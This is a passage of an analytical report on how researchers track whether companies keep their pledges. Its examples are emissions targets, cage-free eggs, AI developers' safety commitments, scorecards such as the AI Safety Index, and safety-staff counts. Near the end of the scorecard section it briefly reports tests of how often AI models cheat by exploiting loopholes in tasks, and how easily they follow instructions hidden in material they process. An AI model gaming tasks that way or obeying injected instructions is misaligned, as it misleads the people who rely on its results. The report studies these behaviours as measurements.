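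Violations deserve more weight than the ratings because they are closer to the conduct that the statement describes. However, agencies may inspect famous companies more often and so catch more of their offences. More frequent inspection can't explain the emissions results, which don't depend on inspectors. Leaving Russia was real conduct and could be costly, but the difference was small, and companies that already had less to lose there may have been more willing to sign. Neither study can show what signing changed without a credible estimate of what the same companies would have done if they hadn't signed.

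## How are pledges followed to their deadlines?

A promise with a date is easier to test than a general one, because on a known day the company has either kept it or not. But many companies say nothing when the deadline passes, and others change the promise beforehand. Trackers (researchers or campaigners who follow a set of promises over time) need rules for these cases before the deadline.

Suppose the clothing company promises to unlock every fire exit in all 240 supplier factories by 30 June next year. A tracker saves a dated copy of the promise, since the company can edit its own website, and writes down what would count as keeping it. The test might be that unannounced inspectors find no locked exits in July at 50 factories chosen at random. The tracker then records progress at regular intervals and settles the awkward cases in advance:

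| What the company does | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| Stops reporting | Record "no report" and keep the pledge in the total |
| Changes the wording | Judge the original promise, and enter the new one separately |
| Extends the deadline | Record a miss on the original date, and note whether the company published a plan |
| Withdraws the pledge | Record the withdrawal and keep the pledge in the total |
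| Merges with another company | Keep following the operations that the promise covered |

The same rules suit AI developers, some of which have rewritten their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the companies' annual answers to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP). They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it buys.

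A target counted as achieved if the company's last report on it put progress at 100 per cent or called it achieved. An unfinished target counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then. By these rules, 633 companies (61 per cent) achieved their targets, 88 (8 per cent) failed and 320 (31 per cent) let them disappear. Only two energy companies reported a failure, but this is weak evidence of success because about 39 per cent of the sector's companies stopped reporting on their targets.

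For disappeared targets that concerned total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could check the outcome because the companies still disclosed their emissions. They found that 63 per cent of these companies would have missed their targets, compared with 12 per cent of companies that did report an outcome. Silence is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove failure, since more than a third of the silent companies they checked had cut enough. Some companies had also replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, and had new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead. A new target may be an improvement, but readers can't learn from it whether the company met the old one.

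The study probably understates how many targets disappeared. It left out companies that stopped answering CDP, on the grounds that mergers and similar events probably explained most of these cases. It also counted a company as having achieved its target if it met one target and dropped another. The "achieved" label relies on the company's own report, which could date from well before 2020, so some companies may have met a target early and then let emissions rise again.

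### Did anyone notice the failures?

Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed to meet their pledges. Of these, 26 acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words. News outlets covered 48 successes, three failures and no disappearances, and the three companies that failed had already admitted it. The news search relied on words in headlines, so it may have missed some stories.

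Investors showed no significant reaction to whether companies met their targets. Companies that failed also saw no significant change in environmental ratings, the tone of news coverage or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment, compared with those that succeeded. The sample included only 88 failures, so small penalties may have gone undetected. But the companies had gained from announcing the targets, with better ratings and more positive coverage afterwards.

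Two of the failures that made the news, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, suggest that publicity can hurt. Their shares fell by 4 and 6 per cent relative to expectations between the day before the article and ten days after it, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but if there is one, companies that admit failure fare worse than companies that go quiet.

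Investors may pay more attention when companies announce targets. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), by the same researchers, used generative AI to find 2,417 announcements and reported that share prices tended to fall afterwards. Prices fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies with larger falls later cut emissions more. By contrast, investors rewarded the incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied whether or not companies used them. One plausible reason for this difference is that investors expected the credible targets to cost money.

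### How much difference can silence make?

Suppose 100 companies make the same pledge. At the deadline 50 report that they have met it, 10 report that they have missed it and 40 are silent. The fulfilment rate is 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent, among those that reported, but 50 per cent of all pledges. The true rate depends on the silent companies:

lowest possible rate = reported met / all pledges = 50 / 100 = 50 per cent

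highest possible rate = (reported met + silent) / all pledges = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent

This range assumes that the reports are true. If five of the 50 companies that claim success are wrong, the lowest possible rate drops to 45 per cent.

Among companies with a known outcome, 88 per cent met their emissions targets. The possible range for all 1,041 companies is 61 to 92 per cent. If 63 per cent of all the disappeared companies missed their targets, as in the group that the researchers could check, the overall rate would be about 72 per cent. That is a better guess than either end of the range, though companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse.

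Extended deadlines can distort the rate in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 40 silent companies move their deadline from 2025 to 2030. A tracker who counts only pledges currently due in 2025 now has 80, so the fulfilment rate rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent even though no more companies have kept their pledges.

### Three fulfilment rates for cage-free eggs

Food companies made most of their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens between 2015 and 2018, under pressure from animal welfare groups. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of such groups founded by The Humane League, publishes a yearly fulfilment rate. Compassion in World Farming, another campaign group, runs a tracker of large food businesses called EggTrack. The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare (BBFAW) rates 149 global food companies. Their latest figures look contradictory:

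| Tracker | What it counts | Share fully cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| Open Wing Alliance, 2025 | Pledges due in 2024 or earlier | 92% |
| EggTrack, published 2026 | 415 pledges due in 2025 | 48% |
| BBFAW, latest edition | Companies that use eggs, with or without a pledge | 18% |

The alliance's figure, reported in Ethical Marketing News' *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, covers 1,147 companies and includes companies that met their commitments late. The EggTrack figure, from Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, covers a deadline that had only just passed. The BBFAW figure comes from FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns*, which also reports that 69 per cent of the companies had made a pledge.

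The 92 per cent rate is unlikely to last. According to Open Wing Alliance (2026), more than 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025, nearly as many as in all earlier years together. If companies had kept 48 per cent of those, as in EggTrack's sample, the combined rate would be about 71 per cent. Companies that chose early deadlines may have found the change easiest.

The alliance's rates are also hard to compare from year to year. In the 2024 edition, companies had kept 89 per cent of 1,342 pledges due by 2023 (Open Wing Alliance, *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*). A list of everything due so far should grow each year, so the drop to 1,147 in the later edition means either that it counts companies instead of pledges or that some pledges left the list. Companies also had until July to report for the later edition, but only until April for the earlier one. In the discussion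 under Betts's *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, Betts replied that the rate would have risen even with an April cut-off. A reader there pointed out that the rate counts a small café chain and a supermarket giant equally. If the biggest egg buyers are the slowest, 92 per cent overstates the change for hens.

EggTrack publishes a second figure, the average share of eggs that are cage-free, which rose from 75 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent. The average covers only pledges on which companies report, which in 2023 was 511 of 715, according to Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack 2023 celebrates continued cage free progress* (2024). Counting unreported pledges as zero would have cut the 2023 average to about 54 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded cage-free campaigns, uses this cautious assumption in its comparison of European retailers. The average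 can also rise because companies with low figures stop reporting, even if no more hens are kept cage-free.

### How much rests on companies' own reports?

Nearly all the evidence on whether companies fulfil their pledges comes from the companies themselves. A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly says so, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Campaigners press companies for figures, but many did not reply for a Humane League report on US restaurants, and all its data came from what companies had published (Faunalytics' *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants*). In the alliance's 2024 figures, only 7 per cent of pledges had no report, so even if all of those had been fulfilled, the rate would rise only from 89 to 96 per cent. False or generous claims of success could affect the rate more, and nobody independently inspects most of them.

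Whether a pledge counts as fulfilled also depends on which kinds of egg one chooses to count. A company may buy eggs in their shells, as liquid or powder, and inside other products. EggTrack tracks these categories separately, and since its first report (Compassion in World Farming, 2017) it has marked a category red if the company doesn't report on it. At Sodexo UK & Ireland, 99 per cent of shell eggs are cage-free, but only 59 per cent of egg products are. UK companies average 97 per cent across the pledges they report on, yet only 31 of the 49 tracked have finished switching to cage-free eggs in every category.

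Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, announced in 2026 that it had reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, credits made up 38 per cent of that total. Credits let a buyer pay for cage-free production elsewhere while its own eggs may still come from caged hens. Open Wing Alliance (2026) counted the pledge as fulfilled and praised the company for publishing the breakdown. Credits may help as many hens as buying cage-free eggs directly, but groups that track pledges should decide whether credits count before a company asks to use them.

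Campaigners sometimes infer too much from a company's failure to report. In January 2026 the alliance listed Shake Shack among chains that had not reported fulfilling their cage-free pledges, and said in the same release that the listed chains were still buying eggs from caged hens. But Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* gives Shake Shack as an example of a large chain that has managed to find cage-free eggs. One may be describing worldwide purchases and the other American ones, but the lack of a report doesn't show which is right.

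### Promises that change before the deadline

Of the 852 pledges in the latest EggTrack report, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50. Only 21 of the postponed pledges came with a revised timeline to full compliance.

A company can also keep its deadline and shrink the promise. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a campaigners' press release that quotes the companies' own documents, gives two examples. Unilever reports 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania in 2023, its latest figure, and says it will drop its global commitment. Under its September 2026 policy, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. A tracker who replaced the old wording with the new would record both promises as kept.

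Chick-fil-A has left its pledge online but now calls its ability to meet the 2026 deadline "uncertain", citing bird flu among other causes. It gives no percentage. Spar in the UK did not report in 2025 and had withdrawn its pledge by the next EggTrack report. If a tracker records such steps each year, campaigners can get a warning while they still have time to act.

Some extensions are reasonable. Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing, but MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025* names it as the only company in Asia-Pacific to publish a detailed regional plan. Nine others extended their deadlines without one. Sodexo's original promise still counts as missed, but its plan gives trackers new dates to check. Compassion in World Farming has itself offered companies more time on a separate pledge about chickens raised for meat, according to Ethical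 Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*.

### Comparing pledges with the national flock

National figures provide a check that no single company can shape. Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026) puts the cage-free share of egg production at 82 per cent in the UK, 47 per cent in the US and 21 per cent in Canada. If companies buying 40 per cent of Canada's eggs all claimed to be fully cage-free, some of the claims would have to be wrong unless the companies imported eggs. Sales data are more directly comparable with the pledges. BakeryAndSnacks' *UK companies must crack on with cage-free egg pledges* (2025) reports that Kantar, a market research company, found that 87.3 per cent of shell eggs sold by UK retailers in mid-2025 were cage-free.

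These figures suggest that many companies changed what they buy, but they don't show how much the pledges contributed. Ten US states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Walmart's eggs are 27 per cent cage-free in the US but 9 per cent in Canada, and Costco's are 85 per cent in the US but 23 per cent in Canada, so local laws and supply probably matter a good deal.

Disease can also change the national cage-free share. About 75 per cent of the US hens lost to bird flu in recent years lived in cages, compared with about 55 per cent of all US hens. If bird flu killed 30 million of 165 million caged hens and 10 million of 135 million cage-free hens, the cage-free share would rise from 45 to 48 per cent without any farmer removing a cage.

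### Why a pledge that was met may still be symbolic

A company can keep a pledge by doing what it would have done anyway. In the UK, 66 per cent of eggs came from caged hens in 2006, according to Food Ingredients First's *Ten years on, UK retailers face scrutiny from animal welfare groups*, and about 18 per cent did by 2025. Retailers made their pledges around 2016, after this shift had begun, so any that were already nearly cage-free had little left to do.

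Emissions targets have a similar weakness because companies often measure cuts from a year before the announcement. Suppose a company promises in 2016 to cut emissions by 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020, and has already cut them by 16 per cent. It can meet the target by cutting one percentage point a year, less than half its earlier average of nearly three. The pandemic may also have helped some companies reach their 2020 targets by closing offices and factories.

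Once researchers allow for each company's baseline, a missed pledge may reflect more change than a kept one. A restaurant chain that pledges to go 100 per cent cage-free but only gets from 10 to 90 per cent has changed far more of its buying than a chain that keeps the same pledge by going from 98 to 100.

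## What do scorecards of AI developers measure?

Most promises by AI developers contain neither a number nor a date, so researchers can't check whether they were met on time, as they do with cage-free egg pledges. Companies have promised to empower their safety teams, protect children and guard their models against theft, without saying how much would be enough. Outside groups have responded with scorecards, which publicly rate companies against a list of criteria. Some criteria concern what a company does, but many concern only what it has written down or made public.

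### Thirty questions about eight promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. The White House created no procedure for checking whether companies kept their commitments.

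Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to research on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse), advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Each indicator had its own criteria. A company earned the point on trust and safety teams if its documents identified one and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

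The researchers used only what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. They gave a score of 1 if they found enough evidence in these documents and 0 if they did not. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's summary, with 11 companies scoring zero. It is 23 per cent in one of the paper's charts, with ten zeros, because the chart credits Palantir with all three points. Palantir's total score is 37 per cent in one version and 47 per cent in the other, but the average total for all companies barely changes.

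Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. If each awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.51, well below the values reported for *ESG-Bench*. The paper attributes the disagreements partly to vague commitments. For example, "protecting children" could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot. The whole team discussed each disagreement and published a justification for every final score, so readers can check the scores.

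Several rules give companies higher scores than the evidence of their conduct supports. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. To treat all companies alike, Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

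The scores also have no baseline. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Testing whether the commitments changed anything would require scoring documents from before July 2023 on the same 30 questions.

### Letter grades from seven reviewers

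The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety tests and journalism. They also surveyed the companies on topics including safety staff and outside testing, and five responded.

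Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can treat as decisive a failure that another considers minor. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domain grades, so the four indicators on existential safety, which concern preparation for AI that could escape human control, count as much as the ten on information sharing.

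Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31. Between editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators, so such a small fall is no evidence that OpenAI's conduct got worse.

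Expert judgement is more useful than yes-or-no questions when a company's behaviour conflicts with its policy. The index has separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for how it has treated people who speak up. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. A checklist that recorded only whether Meta had a policy would have missed this. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out how much the agreement lowered Meta's score.

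The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Its reviewers can catch a contradiction that a journalist or a court case has already exposed, but they can't inspect a company to find one.

### Disclosure, policy or conduct?

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) comes closest to measuring disclosure alone. It scores developers on 100 questions about what they reveal, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

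The average score in 2025 was 17 points lower than in 2024, but the researchers had changed the questions and raised the standard for some of them, so companies did not necessarily disclose less. The companies' cooperation is easier to compare. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, but in 2025 only 30 per cent (seven of 23) did, according to the paper *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

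A disclosure score can also rise while a company's other conduct stays the same. The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) attributes much of the rise to information that companies released during the scoring, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. As with pollution figures, releasing information is a substantive response only if campaigners had demanded openness.

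SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the quality of companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control severe risks. A framework scores better if, for example, it sets measurable thresholds for acting and specifies who is responsible. These ratings can expose an empty policy, but a detailed one may still go unused, like the incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied.

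At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, built its Seoul tracker around this one promise. Because the promise had a deadline, the group could check whether each company published its framework on time as well as how good the framework was. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of safety practices.

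| Scorecard | What it mainly measures | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence that companies kept their commitments | Single study, evidence to December 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | A mixture of disclosure, policy and conduct | Updated July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Annual, last edition December 2025 |
| SaferAI | Quality of safety frameworks | Updated July 2026 |
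| Seoul tracker | Publication and quality of promised frameworks | Tied to a February 2025 deadline |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices and research | Last updated September 2025 |

The update dates for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch come from the Future of Life Institute, which also borrows from both. It uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and SaferAI's indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers do the grading. Agreement among these scorecards is therefore not fully independent evidence. Similarly, Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the transparency index, which two of them helped to create.

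Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring conduct. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a new tracker of such tests from the company Gray Swan. The tracker includes tests of how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

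But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to manipulate through instructions hidden in the material it processed. A single grade for Google would hide this difference. Such tests also can't assess much of what campaigners criticise, such as whether a company protects its model weights or treats whistleblowers fairly.

### What does silence count for?

A developer that keeps its model weights on a secure system but tells nobody scores zero under Wang and colleagues' rule, the same as a developer with no security at all. The Future of Life Institute leaves this kind of security out of its index because companies so rarely disclose it, so it doesn't affect a developer's grade there.

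The choice can change a total considerably. For example, a company's documents might show that it follows 15 of the 30 practices on a scorecard and doesn't follow 5, without mentioning the other 10.

- If silence counts as zero, the company scores 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent.
- If the scorecard drops unanswered questions, it scores 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.
- Its true score could be anywhere from 50 to 83 per cent.

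Suppose the company deletes the pages that reveal its five failures. Its score stays at 50 per cent if the scorecard counts unanswered questions as zero, but rises to 100 per cent if it leaves them out. The first rule therefore gives companies a reason to publish, while the second rewards them for hiding bad news.

A company that discloses nothing about a practice scores zero, whatever it actually does. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a security system may help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. They reply that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm. That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but it doesn't show that those that disclose nothing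 have poor security.

Leaving reviewers to judge missing information doesn't produce a consistent rule. When the institute's panel graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. The clearest solution is to publish how many practices were confirmed, contradicted or unknown at each company. Anyone who wants a single score can then choose how to count the unknowns and see how much that choice changes the result.

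### Do the raters' opinions affect the grades?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute also runs public campaigns, and it organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. One indicator in its scorecard is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can gain credit for agreeing with its rater. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

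The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gave them absolute standards and the same published evidence. It also concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgements. A strict panel might lower every company's grade without changing the order. A rough test of whether the panel's views affect the order is to leave out existential safety, where they probably matter most. The top four companies stay in the same order, with average published letter grades across the other five domains of 2.80 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI, 2.14 for Google DeepMind and 1.26 for Meta. However, the panel's views may also affect the grades in those five domains.

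Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights. Releasing the weights lets its customers add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, and preventing this is much harder once anyone can download the weights.

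But openness explains at most part of Mistral's poor results. Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the survey while keeping its models open, but it did neither. In the transparency index, developers that release their models' weights score higher on average than those that don't, yet Mistral's score fell by 37 points in 2025.

Money can influence ratings too, especially if the rater also sells services to the companies it rates. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, whose model it also rates. Nvidia's model still did worst on the test of vulnerability to hidden instructions. Raters could make bias easier to detect by disclosing their funding and publishing each reviewer's grades, without names if necessary. Readers could then see whether one reviewer's opinions account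 for a company's position.

### How should a scorecard treat a rewritten promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on public plans for safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

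Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also thought a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards more capable models would need.

Critics on the Future of Life Institute's panel replied that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The panel said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. If each company may relax its safeguards because its competitors have done so, all of them can end up with weak ones.

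Anthropic's pledge to pause mattered most when competitors pressed ahead, because pausing would hurt the company most then. A condition that releases it from pausing in that situation is therefore a major change. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that is relevant to whether the new policy is wiser, not to whether the company kept its old promise.

The index's grades don't capture this well. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the edition before the rewrite to B− in the edition after it. Reviewers condemned the loss of the pause commitment, but they also considered the new framework the most detailed in the industry and noted its provisions for outside review. The change of panel may also have contributed. The grade describes the policy as it stood in June 2026, and a company can improve a policy in several ways while removing the part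 that would have required the biggest sacrifice.

The clothing company could do the same thing. Suppose it once promised to stop buying from any factory that locked its exits, but now promises only to consider stopping if its competitors do. It also promises to publish a detailed yearly report on exits. Outsiders would learn more about the factories, but a factory that locked its exits would be less likely to lose the company's business.

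Scorers can handle this by applying the rule for changed pledges, which is to judge the original promise and enter the new one separately. Anthropic's old commitment depended on an event instead of a date, so scorers must first establish whether that event had occurred. If Anthropic's models had reached the point that required a pause and the company carried on, it broke the promise. If they had not, scorers should record that the company withdrew the promise before it fell due. A withdrawal is less serious than a breach, but it still justifies giving less weight to the company's next conditional promise.

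The new commitments need their own entries and tests, such as whether the risk reports appear and whether outsiders review them. The tracker should also compare the two versions clause by clause and mark each change as stronger, weaker or neutral. Combining these marks into one grade would let several small improvements cancel out the loss of the pause.

### Records that the law now requires

Scorecards have depended on what companies chose to reveal, but new laws require developers to produce some of the records scorecards need. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

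| Required record | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| **California:** safety framework, and any material change with the reasons for it | The public |
| **California:** a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| **California:** critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | A state emergency agency |
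| **EU AI Act:** a summary of the content used to train a model | The public |
| **EU AI Act:** technical documentation | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| **EU code:** safety frameworks and model reports for the most capable models | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |

California's rule on changes is especially useful for tracking how companies rewrite their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so researchers no longer have to spot edits to a web page themselves. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because exaggerating now carries a legal risk, these documents are somewhat better evidence than ordinary publicity.

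These disclosures are still the company's own accounts. California's law lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and incident reports don't go directly to the public. The law also lets each developer decide how demanding its framework is. It can require Anthropic to explain why it dropped a promise to pause, but it can't require the company to restore that promise. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.

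The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these laws as background but did not make compliance a condition for any grade. A rater could use the laws more directly by recording a breach when a developer has not published a report the law requires. Where the law does not require disclosure, as with most details of weight security, the rater should record an undisclosed practice as unknown.

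## What can the number of safety staff show?

An AI developer has to pay its safety staff, so their number reflects what the company does more directly than a published policy does. But it measures effort, not results. Even the effort is hard to measure, because people disagree about what counts as safety work and the leading companies don't publish staff figures.

### Who counts as safety staff?

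At least five kinds of work could qualify. Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 employees, of whom 400 are researchers or research engineers:

| Work | What the staff do | All staff | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Study how to make models pursue the goals people intend | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Check whether a model could, for example, help build a biological weapon | 20 | 20 |
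| Misuse prevention | Build filters and ban abusive accounts | 60 | 30 |
| Security | Protect model weights and computer systems | 80 | 0 |
| Content moderation | Review harmful text and images | 110 | 0 |

A narrow definition covers only the first two rows, or 50 people. A broad one covers all five, or 300 people, of whom 80 are research staff. The safety share then depends on both the definition and the total:

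| | Share of all 2,000 staff | Share of 400 research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Broad definition | 15% | 20% |

All four figures are correct, though the highest is eight times the lowest. A careless writer could also divide all 300 safety staff by the 400 research staff and get 75 per cent.

The right definition of safety staff depends on what critics object to. If they say the developer neglects the risk of AI escaping human control, the narrow definition fits best. Hiring 100 more content moderators would raise safety staff, broadly defined, from 15 to 19 per cent of all staff without responding to that criticism. If critics object to chatbots that encourage self-harm, the people who build filters and review conversations matter more. Security staff are harder to classify, because a developer has commercial reasons to guard its model weights even without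 pressure over safety.

Many people spend only part of their time on safety. If 200 engineers on other teams each spend a tenth of their time on it, they add the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. A developer that hands moderation to a contractor will report fewer safety staff, even if just as many people review the material.

As a company grows, its number of safety staff can rise while their share of the workforce falls. If the developer grows to 4,000 employees and its narrow safety staff grows from 50 to 75, the team becomes 50 per cent larger, but its share falls from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. The company can then truthfully say that its safety team is growing even as critics correctly point out that safety is a shrinking part of the company.

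### 373 people at four companies

Olson (2026) gives a rough public estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column. The companies would not give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to investigate. According to the full column, carried by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

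Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, using a broad definition of safety work that included alignment, security and protecting users' mental health. It also looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", among safety fellows on temporary contracts, and among participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, which would make the share too high. But the search would miss staff whose public profiles don't reveal what they work on.

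OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is a reasonable objection to a count based on job titles, but Anthropic could provide a better count by publishing the number of full-time equivalents working on safety.

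Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be under 7 per cent. The estimate is therefore fair evidence that people who work mainly on safety are a small minority at these companies. It's too rough to rank the companies, and a single count can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

The number of safety staff also can't show how many people would be enough. Olson mentions in the column that a core team of about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Olson's point was that such projects attract attention out of proportion to their staff, but the example also shows that a small team can achieve a great deal.

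### Asking the companies directly

In the survey for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for a narrower figure, the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from more fundamental research.

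Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" for its Safety Center, which it said works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, but none of the three gave staff numbers. Their answers show what work the companies count as safety research, but not how many people do it.

The institute's rule prevents double counting but leaves out people like the 200 engineers in the example. Anthropic has the same complaint about the Glass.ai count. It would be better to ask companies for the number of full-time equivalents in each kind of safety work, along with total research staff, on the same date every year. Companies could still classify people generously, but a sudden reclassification would be easier to spot.

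Without such figures, outsiders have to guess. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the number of people working on AI safety. In the discussion under it, the author says he guessed what fraction of the staff at non-technical organisations focused on AI safety. One reader questioned why the count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

### Do job postings show a company's priorities?

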